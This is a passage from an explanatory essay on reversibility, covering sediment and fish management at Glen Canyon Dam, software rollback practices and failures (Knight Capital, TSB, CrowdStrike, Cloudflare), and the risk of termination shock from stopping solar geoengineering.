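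The April 2023 flood tested whether officials could wait until spring to use the sand. They had usually held floods in autumn, because large winter releases for hydropower would otherwise carry the new sand away. Drought had made the winter releases unusually small, so the sand was still there in April. Grams, Topping and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of controlled floods for sediment management on the Colorado River*, found that the flood built bars at least as well as earlier floods had. In 2024 the Interior Department changed the rules so that officials could count sand over a whole year and postpone an autumn flood until spring.

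The programme has also tested predictions about insects, which the fish eat. Midges lay their eggs at the waterline, and the eggs dry out if the river drops. In four summers between 2018 and 2022, operators kept releases steady at weekends to protect the eggs. After the first three, scientists had found more caddisflies but not the increase in midges they had predicted.

### Why officials skip floods

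A flood lowers Lake Powell until smaller releases in other months make up the difference. This matters more when the lake is already low, and drought stopped the floods after 2018 (Sevigny, 2022, *Drought puts a stop to artificial floods that have helped restore habitat*). In one year during this period, officials withheld a flood even though sand conditions were favourable, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal. A Reclamation manager said their review had found that a flood would have unacceptable effects.

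The 2023 release also damaged the outlet pipes through cavitation, in which low pressure in fast-moving water creates vapour bubbles that collapse violently enough to pit metal. The Glen Canyon Institute, a campaign group, points out that operators had used the pipes with the lake this low only once before, in 1965, and that cavitation occurred then too. It cites a 2024 memorandum in which Reclamation judged the pipes unsafe for long-term use.

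If the lake fell too low to run the turbines, these pipes would be the main way to get water past the dam. Releasing a flood at low water therefore risks damaging pipes that people downstream may later need. In spring 2025 officials skipped a flood because of work on the dam and in the river below it, according to Coyote Gulch's *Feds won't flood the #GrandCanyon this spring* (2025).

Controlling smallmouth bass now competes with floods for use of the same pipes. In what the Bureau of Reclamation calls "cool mix" releases, operators send cold, deep water through the outlets and mix it with warmer water from the turbines. They aim to keep the river below about 60°F (15.5°C) so that bass do not spawn. These releases last for months, so they cost much more than a flood. Reclamation's *LTEMP Experiments Update* (2026) gives the results for the first two years.

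| Year | How far downstream officials aimed to cool the river | Dates | Cost | Young bass found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | River mile 61 | 9 July to 18 November | About $19 million | None |
| 2025 | River mile 30 | 3 August to 20 October | $6.5 million | None |

These results suggest that cooling works, though they cover only two seasons. By 2025 engineers had also altered a warm backwater where bass could breed, so cooling was not the only measure that year. In minutes published by the Bureau of Reclamation (2025), its regional director, Wayne Pullan, said the 2024 releases had allowed time to develop longer-term strategies.

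### The decisions of 2025 and 2026

Enough sand had accumulated for a flood in autumn 2025, but the team recommended against it, mainly because a lapse in federal funding had left too few staff to monitor the results. A flood would have moved the sand whether or not anyone measured it. But officials justify the floods as experiments, so the lack of monitoring also meant missing a chance to restore the canyon.

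Under the 2024 rules, officials could carry the unused sand forward in their accounts and count it toward a flood in spring 2026. The Paria had delivered between 860,000 and 1.1 million tonnes since July 2024, but by early 2026 little more than 330,000 tonnes of it remained in Marble Canyon. As sand builds up on the bed and becomes finer, the river carries more of it away.

According to the programme's summary of its May 2026 meeting, which is labelled as AI-generated and may contain errors, one option for that summer was a small flood of 32,400 cubic feet per second for 12 hours on 23 June. Support was mixed. Some members wanted to learn what a short, low flood could do for beaches and archaeological sites, while others worried about the low flows forecast for the river and about running two experiments at once.

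Most of the team supported another cool-water release, this time aimed at river mile 15. The summary gives a median cost of $24–25 million, close to the $25 million reported by The Washington Times (2026). That is more than twice the adaptive management programme's annual budget, which the summary lists as about $10.6 million after a cut of roughly 15 percent.

In August, Reclamation decided against the cool-water release because of "significant hydropower generation concerns" (Newsday, 2026). The river below the dam was about 69°F (20.5°C) and had regularly exceeded the threshold for more than a month. An association of power customers welcomed the decision because utilities would have had to spend millions on replacement energy that was less likely to be renewable. Matt Rice of the conservation group American Rivers called it disappointing and said he hoped it was not "a death sentence"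 for the chub. *At Glen Canyon Dam, Trump Administration Privileges Hydropower over Ecosystems* (Walton, 2026) reported in September that the administration had decided against environmental and recreational releases even though conditions had met the scientific thresholds for them.

Lake Powell fell to a record low in mid-August, according to ABC13 Houston's *Lake Powell hits record low, threatening key water and electricity supply* (2026). At the end of September it was 3,518 feet above sea level, only 28 feet above the minimum for generating power (Trapnell 2026, *Shrinking Lake Powell and Lake Mead Water Levels Spark New Record*). Reclamation was releasing extra water from the Flaming Gorge reservoir upstream to keep the lake from falling further (KSL, *More water being released from Flaming Gorge to help Lake Powell*). Officials therefore had good reason to protect both the turbines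 and the outlet pipes. But the low water also made the river warmer, so cooling became more expensive when the fish needed it most.

Budget cuts will also reduce the evidence available. The May summary projected that the budget would fall again in 2027, to about $10.2 million. Modelling of how sandbars respond to flows is unfunded from 2025 to 2027, according to a presentation published by the Bureau of Reclamation (2026).

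### What a later decision could reverse

Operators can easily change a season's releases. If a flood or a new flow pattern works badly, they can stop it within days and try something else the following year. This makes the dam a good place for experiments, as long as they don't damage its pipes.

The lost sand is much harder to replace. Topping and colleagues estimate that the river has eroded more than 28 million tonnes since 1963. At the Paria's recent rate of delivery, replacing that much would take roughly 40 to 50 years even if none of the new sand washed away, though sand from the Little Colorado would shorten this. Between 30 and 50 percent of the sand in the bars dates from before the dam, so floods are partly rearranging old sand that the river can no longer replace from upstream. Scientists suggested in 2006 bringing in sand trapped behind the dam, but that would be a large engineering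 project, not a change to the release schedule.

An established population of bass might be permanent. Reclamation expects efforts to control one to be "difficult, expensive, and likely unsuccessful". If officials decline to cool the river one summer, they can reverse that decision the next year, but they may be unable to remove the fish that spawned in between.

The value of a cool-water release therefore depends on how much it reduces the chance of a permanent invasion. If it reduces that chance by 10 percentage points, spending $25 million is worthwhile only if avoiding the invasion is worth more than $250 million. Both the reduction and the value of avoiding an invasion are very uncertain. The cost also recurs every warm year until the lake rises or engineers find a way to keep bass out of the turbines, so power customers can reasonably argue for a permanent solution. But that solution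 will protect the chub much less if bass establish themselves before it is ready.

The dam itself is entrenched in Collingridge's sense. Engineers could modify or remove it, but only by reorganising the water and power supplies built around it.

### Learning without larger choices

Defenders of the programme can point to discoveries that changed its policies, including the timing of floods and the 2024 rules on counting sand. Few of the adaptive management projects that Westgate and colleagues reviewed changed their policies because of what they discovered.

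Applying the lessons has been much harder. By mid-September 2026, nobody had run a flood under the 2024 rules. Topping and colleagues say the shortage of floods has also hampered learning. The programme's administration can be slow too. In September 2017 the advisory group took on the task of considering how to plan for the next 20 years, which came to include agreeing on measures of success. In August 2025 those measures were complete but still under review.

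Critics think the programme studies small adjustments while avoiding the question of whether the dam should keep operating as it does. Public News Service (2019) reported a legal challenge to the long-term plan for the dam. The critic Gary Wockner argued that falling river flows could make the dam inoperable, and that any plan should consider removing it or letting the river run through it. Officials had replied that they did not have to consider this.

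The sand record supports a milder version of the criticism. Most of the erosion since 1963 happened during three or four periods of high releases. In the late 1990s, as the programme was starting, large releases removed about 12 million tonnes of sand. These releases were made partly to balance storage between Lake Powell and Lake Mead downstream. The programme's experiments cannot make up for such losses if the rules on annual releases allow them to recur.

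Salter, Topping and colleagues (2025), in *Reservoir operational strategies for sustainable sand management in the Colorado River*, reached a similar conclusion by modelling the river. The strategies that best sustained sandbars kept the reservoir high enough for floods, timed the floods for autumn, soon after sand arrived, and relaxed the annual release requirements to avoid very high monthly flows. The programme's experts can recommend the autumn floods, but states and federal officials, working outside the programme, set the reservoir levels and annual releases.

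Several of the agreements governing those releases expire in 2026, which gave the government a chance to change them. The states failed to agree on how to share the shrinking river, and the Bureau of Reclamation issued a record of decision on new operating guidelines. The record describes the need to reduce water use while protecting the delivery system. The Glen Canyon Institute objects that Reclamation has repeatedly declined to treat the review behind the guidelines as an infrastructure review, even though the outlet pipes limit how the dam can operate at low water.

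## Rolling back software, and the changes rollback does not undo

Rollback means returning a software system to an earlier version after a faulty change. A software company can often do this faster than the operators of Glen Canyon Dam can end a flood, and rollback is so routine that many companies let computers start it without human approval.

Software is easy to reverse because a program is information. Its maker keeps an exact copy of the old version, and reinstalling it costs almost nothing. If the program runs on the company's own servers, engineers can reach every copy over the network. Busy services handle so many requests that most serious faults show up within minutes, and the engineers who notice a fault can usually withdraw the release themselves. Frequent releases also give them practice. Cloudflare, which carries internet traffic for other companies' websites, started more than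 50 releases of a single system in one week of 2026.

### Limiting and reversing a bad release

In a canary release, engineers release a new version to a small share of users or servers first. Suppose a website receives 1,000,000 requests an hour, and a new version breaks 5 percent of the requests it handles. Engineers notice the fault and withdraw the version after 30 minutes. By then, a full release would have broken 25,000 requests, while a canary release to 1 percent of the traffic would have broken 250.

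A small canary can miss rare faults. If 5,000 requests succeed without a failure, the rule of three excludes only failure rates above about 3 in 5,000. A fault just below that rate would break nearly 600 requests an hour once everyone had the new version. Engineers therefore widen a release in steps and wait after each one, a delay they call bake time.

Some companies keep two copies of their system, one running the old version and one the new. They switch all the traffic to the new copy and leave the old one running, so they can switch back within moments. This requires about twice as many machines. Both copies usually share one database, so switching back doesn't undo changes to the data.

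A feature flag is a setting that turns part of a program on or off without reinstalling it. If a new payment page fails, engineers can turn it off and keep the rest of the release. But a flag can spread a mistake quickly, because a change to it may reach every server at once. On 5 December 2025, a change of this kind caused failures for 28 percent of the applications behind Cloudflare's network for about 25 minutes, according to Cloudflare (2025).

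Engineers can also set alarms that trigger a rollback automatically, for example when the new version's error rate rises well above the old one's. A sensitive alarm will roll back some good releases, but these false alarms do little harm because engineers can release the same version again the next day. By spring 2026, Cloudflare had extended gradual release and automatic rollback from programs to the settings that control them. On one of its main systems, it now sends changes to non-paying customers first, which protects paying customers but leaves the others with more of the risk.

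These methods work best when a fault appears soon after release. On 12 November 2026 a Microsoft outage disrupted Outlook and Teams around the world. According to Spiker (2026), in *Microsoft Explains 'Cascading Failure' That Caused Global Outlook Outage*, the software change behind it had begun rolling out in July and had run worldwide for more than three months without trouble. Microsoft's test laboratories had used a different mix of traffic and less powerful machines. Microsoft (2026) found that the fault appeared only when maintenance had reduced capacity, Teams traffic had moved to the same servers and North American demand was at its peak. A bake time of a few days would probably not have caught that combination.

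### Why data may not go back

A rollback restores the old program but leaves in place any data the new one has written. In an article on safe rollbacks, AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, says the most common reason it could not roll back was a change in how programs store or exchange data.

Its main example is a service whose engineers want to switch its stored records from XML to JSON, another common text format. If they make the switch in one release, the updated servers start writing JSON while the others can still read only XML. Rolling back makes this worse, because then no server can read the JSON records.

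AWS avoids the problem by splitting the change into two releases. The "prepare" release lets every server read JSON, but the servers still write XML. Engineers can safely undo it because no JSON records exist yet. They check that every server has received it and then wait, usually for a few days. The "activate" release starts writing JSON. If it fails, engineers return to the prepare release, which reads both formats.

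Engineers can no longer roll back fully once the activate release writes its first JSON record, because the original program cannot read it. The waiting period gives them time to find problems before then. They must also keep the software able to read XML until they have rewritten every old record.

Even changing one number can require two releases. Suppose servers signal each other every five seconds, and each closes the connection if a signal is late. If engineers lengthen the interval to ten seconds in one release, servers that still have the old version will cut off the updated ones. Engineers should first make every server tolerate a ten-second gap, then slow the signals in a second release.

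The same order works for database changes. Engineers add the new structure first and delete the old one last. For example, a delivery company that stores parcel weights in pounds could move to kilograms this way.

| Step | Can the original program still run? |
|---|---|
| 1. Add an empty column for kilograms | Yes, it ignores the new column |
| 2. Release a program that writes both weights and reads pounds | Yes |
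| 3. Fill in kilograms for existing parcels | Yes |
| 4. Release a program that reads kilograms and still writes both | Yes |
| 5. Release a program that writes only kilograms | **No. Rollback to the original is lost here**, because new parcels have no weight in pounds |
| 6. Delete the column for pounds | No, and the old parcels have now lost their weights in pounds too |

After step 5, engineers could still convert the new weights back to pounds, but they would have to write and run the conversion while customers waited. Some changes discard information, so no conversion can reverse them. A backup can restore the lost information, but only as it was when someone made the copy. If the company restores its midnight backup at noon, it loses twelve hours of orders.

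### Rehearsing a rollback

A rollback can fail even when the old program worked before the release. According to Amazon's paper on its database service DynamoDB (quoted in Willison, 2022), the system's state after a rollback may differ from its state before the release, and testers often forget to check the rollback procedure. The DynamoDB team therefore runs upgrade and downgrade tests before every deployment, then rolls the software back on purpose and checks that everything still works.

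AWS describes a similar rehearsal in three stages. Engineers install the new version on about half of the test servers, then on the rest, and finally restore the old version everywhere. Each stage lasts long enough for every routine task to run at least once. The first stage matters because some faults appear only when old and new versions run side by side. AWS missed such a fault once because its test system had a single server for each service, and another time because it updated all the test servers at once.

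Engineers also need to rehearse emergency access to their own systems. Cloudflare protects its internal tools with its own products, so a failure of its network could lock staff out of the tools needed to repair it. The company built backup ways into 18 important services, and on 7 April 2026 more than 200 staff practised using them.

A recovery system can itself cause a failure. *Six days, six outages* (Kerravala, 2026) lists an outage at the business-software company Workday that affected more than 10,000 companies on 13 November 2026. An accidental connection between Workday's disaster-recovery system and its live databases caused the outage.

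### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012 the American broker Knight Capital tried to fix a faulty release by removing new code, which increased its losses. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the US stock-market regulator, the SEC, explains how.

Knight's router was a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. It still contained Power Peg, a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, engineers moved the counter that told Power Peg when an order was complete, but did not retest the function. In 2012, they wrote code for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange, meant to replace the Power Peg code, and reused the flag that had once turned Power Peg on.

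From 27 July, a technician installed the new code on a few servers at a time but missed one of the eight, and nobody checked the work. The gradual installation did not reveal the mistake, because the orders that would use the new code did not arrive until the exchange's programme opened on 1 August.

Seven servers then handled these orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which kept sending orders to the market because it could no longer detect when to stop. While looking for the cause, staff removed the new code from the seven working servers. That left Power Peg on those servers too, and the incoming orders activated it.

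In about 45 minutes the router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades, and Knight eventually lost more than $460 million. The old code had been harmless for years because no orders carried the flag. By the morning of the rollback, orders did carry it, so the earlier version was no longer safe. Disconnecting the router would have stopped the trading, but Knight had no procedure for deciding when to do so and no automatic limit that would do it. Before the market opened, an internal system had also sent staff 97 emails mentioning a Power Peg error, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

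### TSB

TSB, a British bank with about 5.2 million customers, ran on computer systems belonging to its former owner, Lloyds. After the Spanish bank Sabadell bought it in 2015, TSB arranged to move to a new system built by a Sabadell subsidiary. It transferred most of its customers' data over the weekend of 20 to 22 April 2018.

The transfer succeeded, but the new system did not work properly. Online, mobile and telephone banking failed, and customers who went to a branch instead found long queues and slow computers. The problems reached all 550 branches. According to the *Final Notice* (2022) from the PRA, the regulator responsible for the soundness of British banks, returning to the Lloyds system was largely impossible once the data had moved.

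TSB gradually gave up its ability to reverse its move away from Lloyds. Its contract allowed it to stay until 2024, so it could have postponed the move before it served formal notice. On 10 April the board approved that notice, which committed the bank to leaving. The board met again on 18 April to consider a 972-page memo on whether the bank was ready, and a team began moving the data two days later.

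Better testing might have made a return to the old system unnecessary. The new system had two data centres that were meant to run together, but TSB let the supplier run a key performance test on only one. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2022) concludes that testing both would probably have revealed a fault that later cut off online and mobile banking. TSB's technology staff had treated the choice as purely technical, so the board never considered the risk.

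A gradual move could also have limited the damage. Computer Weekly quotes IBM's account of another financial company that ran several trial migrations and rolled them back before launch. That company then opened its new system to project members, staff and selected customers before anyone else. TSB had moved some services early, but these were simpler than the ones that failed.

TSB did not return to normal until 10 December 2018, more than seven months later. It received 225,492 complaints and paid £32.7 million in redress. In 2022 the two regulators fined it a total of £48.65 million.

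### CrowdStrike

Withdrawing a faulty update may not repair the computers that have already received it. CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a security program that runs in the core of Windows and loads early in startup. On 19 July 2024, the company sent out a file for detecting a new kind of attack. The file required Falcon to check 21 values, but the program supplied only 20, and Windows crashed when Falcon tried to read the missing one.

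CrowdStrike's tests had missed the mismatch because their test files accepted any value for the last item, so Falcon never had to read it. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) adds that the first live updates also accepted any value for that item. Several successful releases had therefore given no evidence about the fault.

CrowdStrike released the update at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later, at 05:27, according to its *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024). Computers that came online after the withdrawal were unaffected. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update had by then affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1 percent of the total. Many of these devices belonged to companies that run critical services.

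CrowdStrike's *Tech Alert Windows crashes related to Falcon Sensor* (2024) acknowledges that some of these computers crashed again before they could download the corrected file. At first, staff had to repair them by hand. Microsoft released a tool for making a USB repair drive, according to SecurityWeek, and CrowdStrike introduced automated repairs on 22 July. About 99 percent of the usual number of computers were back online by 29 July, ten days after a rollback that had taken little more than an hour.

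CrowdStrike already released new versions of Falcon itself in stages, and customers could stay one or two versions behind. It did not stage these smaller updates, which were meant to respond quickly to new attacks. A short delay would have added little risk here, although delay does leave customers exposed for longer. If CrowdStrike had sent the file to 1 percent of the affected computers first and stopped there, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. The company has since added canary testing and staged release for these updates, and lets customers control when they receive them.

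### When recovery takes longer than the rollback

Although Cloudflare had full control of its own machines, in February 2026 it took much longer to repair the damage from a bad change than to stop the change. Some of its customers own blocks of internet addresses, which Cloudflare announces to the rest of the internet so that traffic can reach them. Engineers had written a task to remove blocks that customers no longer wanted. Tuber and Trumic (2026), in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*, explain that the task left a value blank when it requested the list of blocks to remove. The server therefore returned every block, and the task began deleting them all.

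The deletions started at 17:56 UTC, and an engineer stopped the task at 18:46. By then the task had withdrawn about 1,100 of the 4,306 customer blocks. Cloudflare did not restore the last of them until 23:03, so about five sixths of the outage came after the faulty task had stopped.

Customers could restore most of the blocks themselves by announcing them again. For about 300, the task had also deleted the settings that linked them to Cloudflare's services, so engineers had to send those settings back out to every machine on the network. Customers' settings and the network's live state shared a database, which made it harder to return to an earlier state. Cloudflare had written the faulty task as part of a programme to make its changes safer. It now plans to keep separate snapshots of working settings and to block deletions that happen too fast.

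Restarting can also overload a system. During a Google Cloud outage in June 2025, recovering machines sent requests to the same infrastructure at once, and Google had to slow the restart. ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature* reports that this added two hours and 40 minutes. When Microsoft's Azure cloud service failed that October, Microsoft restored traffic gradually to avoid such an overload, according to Boston University's *RESOLVED* (2025).

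### Effects outside the system

Even a perfect rollback restores only the machines and data that engineers control. If the faulty program has already acted on the outside world, the engineers need a compensating action, a new action that offsets the earlier one without erasing it.

| Effect | Compensating action | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Payment to the wrong person | Refund the payer and ask for the money back | The recipient may have spent it |
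| Message sent by mistake | Send a correction | People may have acted on the message |
| Leaked password | Replace it | An intruder may already have used it |
| Leaked medical record | Warn the patient | Strangers still know what it contained |
| Opened valve | Close it | The liquid has escaped |

Engineers can plan these actions in advance. Suppose a travel website books a flight, then a hotel, then charges the customer's card. It stores a cancellation for each booking. If the hotel is full, the website cancels the flight and never charges the card. The charge comes last because it is the hardest step to reverse. Similarly, an email service can wait half a minute before sending each message so that the writer can cancel it.

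Compensating actions can also fail, or cost more than the original mistake. Knight could not erase its 4 million trades, so it had to close billions of dollars in unwanted positions through further trading, and lost $460 million doing so. It also could not change the prices at which other investors had already traded. In 37 stocks, prices had moved by more than 10 percent while Knight accounted for over half of the trading.

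### Fixing forward

Engineers can fix forward instead of rolling back, by writing a new version that corrects the fault. Rollback is usually quicker because nobody has to understand the fault first. In the earlier example, the fully released version broke 50,000 requests an hour. A rollback that takes five minutes lets about 4,200 more requests fail, while a correction that takes two hours lets 100,000 fail. Engineers writing a correction under pressure may also introduce a second fault.

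But sometimes the old version is worse, because it may have a security hole that attackers know about or be unable to read the newest data. After several months, other programs may also depend on the new version, so removing it would break them. In these cases, engineers can often limit the damage by turning off the faulty feature while they prepare a fix.

TSB could not roll back to its old system, so it had to repair the new one, and it had not prepared for a long repair. In its practice exercises, TSB assumed that staff would resolve incidents within a few days. Its incident guides covered only the first 48 hours, but many of the problems took weeks to fix.

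## Solar geoengineering, where stopping brings its own harm

The operators of a solar geoengineering programme could easily stop it. But if it had run for several decades, a sudden stop could warm the planet several times faster than greenhouse gases alone would have.

The best-studied method is stratospheric aerosol injection. High-flying aircraft would release sulphur dioxide or fine particles into the stratosphere, the layer of air above most weather. Winds would spread them into a thin haze that reflects a little sunlight back to space, as the haze from a large volcanic eruption does. Nobody has tried this on a scale that would affect the climate, but it looks cheap. *The Risk of Termination Shock From Solar Geoengineering* (Parker and Irvine, 2018) assumed that a very large programme would need about $50 billion of equipment and cost $12.5 billion a year to run.

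The haze is also reversible, because its particles soon fall out of the air. Measurements after volcanic eruptions suggest that about 37 percent would remain a year after the last flight and 14 percent after two years. If the haze damaged the ozone layer, for example, governments could ground the aircraft and wait for it to clear. But the cooling would disappear with the haze, while the greenhouse gases would still be there.

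### Why the warming returns quickly

Reflecting sunlight masks the warming from greenhouse gases without removing the gases. Carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, so if emissions continue, operators have to inject more reflective particles each year to hold the temperature steady, and the gap between the actual temperature and what it would be without the programme widens. *The Geoengineering Put* (2026), an economic model of these programmes, treats this masked warming as an "ecological debt". If injections stop, the masked warming arrives within years, although it took decades to build up. Climate scientists call this jump in temperature termination shock.

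Parker and Irvine argue that such a shock would occur only if the programme was providing substantial cooling, stopped suddenly and stayed off for many months or longer. They tentatively estimate that stopping becomes dangerous once the cooling reaches a few tenths of a degree, roughly the amount that a decade of global warming would cancel.

### How much warming, and how soon

Williamson, Cox and Nijsse (2018), in *Theoretical foundations of emergent constraints*, describe a simple model that divides the climate into two layers. The air and upper ocean respond within a few years, while the deep ocean takes centuries. Adding up the model's response over time gives the warming t years after the masked heating returns:

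W(t) = (F/λ) × [a_f(1 − e^(−t/τ_f)) + a_s(1 − e^(−t/τ_s))].

F is the heating the particles had been cancelling, in watts per square metre. λ is the extra heat the planet sends back to space for each degree it warms, so F/λ is the eventual warming. The fast layer contributes a share a_f of this warming over a timescale τ_f, and the slow layer contributes a_s over τ_s. The shares are typically 3/5 and 2/5, and the timescales are typically 4 and 250 years. *Long-range persistence in global surface temperatures* (2017) gives an average λ of 1.13 across climate models.

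The table applies these values to a small programme that masks 0.3°C of eventual warming and a large one that masks 2°C. Masking 2°C requires cancelling 2.26 watts per square metre, about two thirds of the heating from doubling carbon dioxide. The figures allow for the particles' gradual fall and exclude warming from new emissions.

| Masked warming | How the programme ends | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years | Fastest ten years |
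|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3°C | Sudden stop | 0.02°C | 0.11°C | 0.16°C | 0.16°C |
| 2°C | Sudden stop | 0.10°C | 0.76°C | 1.10°C | 1.10°C |
| 2°C | Phased out over 5 years | 0.01°C | 0.37°C | 0.96°C | 1.02°C |
| 2°C | Phased out over 10 years | Under 0.01°C | 0.19°C | 0.67°C | 0.89°C |
| 2°C | Phased out over 100 years | Under 0.01°C | 0.02°C | 0.07°C | 0.15°C |

For comparison, Parker and Irvine note that the fastest warming is about 0.2°C per decade in an optimistic emissions scenario and about 0.5°C in a very high one. Stopping the small programme adds less than 0.2°C per decade, while stopping the large one adds about 1°C. Phasing out the large programme over ten years reduces the warming in the worst decade by only about a fifth.

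The first-year figures may be too low. Parker and Irvine cite results from other climate models in which about a quarter of the eventual warming occurs within a year of a sudden change in heating. The two-layer model gives 13 percent before allowing for the particles. The ten-year figures are more reliable. *Building Interpretable Climate Emulators for Economics* (2024) gives the standard deviation of λ across models as 0.31. Changing λ by that much alters the eventual warming by 20 to 40 percent, but the first decade's warming by only 10 to 20 percent.

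### What the climate models show

Full climate models behave in much the same way. *The impact of abrupt suspension of solar radiation management* (Jones, Haywood and colleagues, 2013) compared 11 of them in G2, an experiment in the Geoengineering Model Intercomparison Project (GeoMIP). Carbon dioxide rose by 1 percent a year from its preindustrial level, while the modellers dimmed the sun just enough to offset the warming. After 50 years they restored full sunlight and ran the models for another 20.

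When geoengineering stopped, the world was on average 0.12°C warmer than before industrialisation, compared with 1.33°C without geoengineering (about 1.3°C in the two-layer model). The gap then closed with a timescale of 6.3 years, so about four fifths of it disappeared within a decade. In that decade the planet warmed on average 4.1 times as fast as it would have under steadily rising carbon dioxide alone, though the models ranged from 2.4 to 7.0 times.

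Rainfall increased 6.9 times as fast as in the run without geoengineering, and Arctic sea ice shrank 4.3 times as fast in the five models with usable data. The models consistently showed land and high latitudes warming fastest, but their results differed on where rainfall would change and how plant growth would respond.

Jones and colleagues stress that G2 was a test of how far models agree, not a forecast. The models also dimmed the sun instead of simulating particles that fall slowly, so the warming returned more abruptly than it would after real flights ended.

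Wildlife would have trouble keeping up with such a change. In another GeoMIP experiment, G4, aircraft inject 5 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide a year from 2020 to 2070 and then stop, while greenhouse gases follow a middling path. Ecologists have used this experiment to estimate how fast species would have to move to stay in the climate they are used to. SRM360's *What Is Termination Shock?* reports that species would have to move almost three times as fast after the stop as under the same emissions without geoengineering. On land, the typical speed needed was about 10 kilometres a year, while animals have been shifting their ranges by an average of less than 2 kilometres a year in response to recent warming.

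Recent experiments test less abrupt endings. *Atmospheric Methane Removal as a Third Climate Intervention* (2026) simulates five-year phase-outs starting in 2050, 2060 or 2070. It also includes programmes that remove carbon dioxide or methane from the air, and ends one kind of programme at a time. The comparison is useful because stopping solar geoengineering brings back all the heating it had been cancelling, whereas stopping carbon removal does not return the captured carbon to the air.

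### Cleaner shipping fuel in 2020

People have already removed a smaller cooling haze. On 1 January 2020 the International Maritime Organization, the UN agency for shipping, cut the limit on sulphur in most ships' fuel from 3.5 to 0.5 percent to protect people's health. Sulphur particles from ships' exhaust had been accidentally cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight and brightening low clouds. Rain washes these particles out of the air within days, so the cooling they provided disappeared almost at once.

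Estimates of the added heating range from less than 0.1 to about 0.5 watts per square metre, with most towards the lower end. In the two-layer model, 0.1 watts per square metre would warm the planet by about 0.04°C in five years, and 0.5 would warm it by about 0.19°C. Even the higher figure is far below the shock from stopping a large geoengineering programme. The effect is difficult to measure because the pandemic and natural variations such as El Niño affected temperatures in the same years.

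The wide range of estimates matters for planning an exit, because operators would need to know how much warming they were masking. The effect of a deliberate programme should be easier to measure than that of exhaust from thousands of ships. *A proposal for the safety and controllability requirements* (2026) would require monitoring that can measure the particles' local effect on incoming and outgoing heat to within about 10 percent.

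### The case that a shock is unlikely

Parker and Irvine argued that researchers had studied the damage from termination shock but largely ignored how likely it was. They think it would be fairly easy to make such a shock unlikely.

Their first reason is that the cooling would fade slowly after flights stopped. A month after the last flight, 92 percent of the particles would still be in the stratosphere, and it would take more than eight months for half of them to fall out. If flights resumed within a few months, temperatures would barely have changed. SRM360 describes a study in which a one-year interruption reduced the cooling by 20 percent, and the cooling then recovered without a rapid rise in temperature. If the cooling came from spraying sea salt to brighten clouds, there would be only weeks to resume, because that effect fades within days.

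Any country with a spare fleet could use the delay to take over a disrupted programme. A large programme would need hundreds of aircraft at many airfields, so an earthquake or a terrorist attack would probably disable only part of it, though a cyberattack might disable it all. The country could also afford to take over after a severe disaster. Parker and Irvine calculate that China or the United States could lose 70 percent of its economy and still run the programme for less than 1 percent of what was left. By comparison, the Second World War reduced Europe's output by 21 percent.

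A government could also end the programme on purpose. But if several countries were able to run it, opponents would have to stop all of them, and would have to prefer a sudden shock to a slow phase-out. Parker and Irvine compare these opponents to people who opposed a nuclear power station near their homes but, once it was running, would want it decommissioned safely rather than have it melt down.

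### Objections

McKinnon replies in *The Panglossian politics of the geoclique* that these precautions depend on countries and companies trusting each other for decades, perhaps centuries. Spreading airfields around the world does little good if every aircraft needs a nozzle from one factory. A complete second set of equipment in other countries would avoid this problem, but it would at least double the cost and require even more cooperation.

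A country could instead keep a complete spare fleet of its own. McKinnon thinks this could start an arms race, because whoever took over after a failure would control the world's temperature. A country with a spare fleet might also sabotage the shared one. That seems a dangerous gamble, since the saboteur would suffer the shock too if its own fleet failed or others attacked it in return. Still, because sabotage is possible, more spare fleets do not automatically make a programme safer.

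McKinnon also points out that governments have failed to cut emissions even though they could afford to. So Parker and Irvine's cost figures don't show that anyone would pay. The comparison is imperfect, because a government that let the flights lapse would face the consequences within a few years, while most of the damage from emissions comes later and falls on other people. Still, governments neglect cheap precautions, as the operator of Stocamine did when it let the galleries decay. Parker and Irvine themselves mention the failed flood defences in New Orleans and the Fukushima nuclear plant's exposure to a tsunami. They reply that countries need only avoid being wildly irrational, and they do not claim that anyone would build the robust system they describe.

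The two sides also disagree about how policy should treat worst cases. Parker and Irvine say that worst cases alone cannot guide policy because risk depends on how likely a harm is as well as how large. McKinnon answers that nobody can estimate the probability that cooperation will last for decades, so planners should begin with the worst cases. Following the philosopher Henry Shue, she argues that precaution does not require an exact probability when the possible loss is enormous and people understand how it could happen.

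A disaster that grounded every fleet would be harder to guard against. Tang and Kemp (2024), in *A Fate Worse Than Warming?*, consider a solar storm as strong as the one in 1859. It would probably disrupt electricity for months and possibly years. Aviation and satellites would be especially vulnerable, so the storm could ground the main and spare fleets together for longer than the particles would last. People would then face rapid warming while their power, transport and food supplies were failing. A nuclear war or a severe pandemic could have the same effect.

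Parker and Irvine accept this danger but say it is not unique to geoengineering, since the loss of farming or health care would also make any global disaster worse. This is true, but people can still choose whether to depend on geoengineering, which they cannot do with farming. The danger also depends on the amount of cooling. *A Fate Worse Than Warming?* (2021), an earlier version of Tang and Kemp's work, concludes that a small, well-coordinated programme would carry negligible risk.

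The length of the programme matters as much as the risk in any one year. *The Geoengineering Put* assumes a constant chance of a permanent stop. Nobody knows that chance, but at 0.1 percent a year the probability of a stop within a century would be about 10 percent, and at 1 percent a year it would be 63 percent. The delays and spare fleets would have to work throughout the century.

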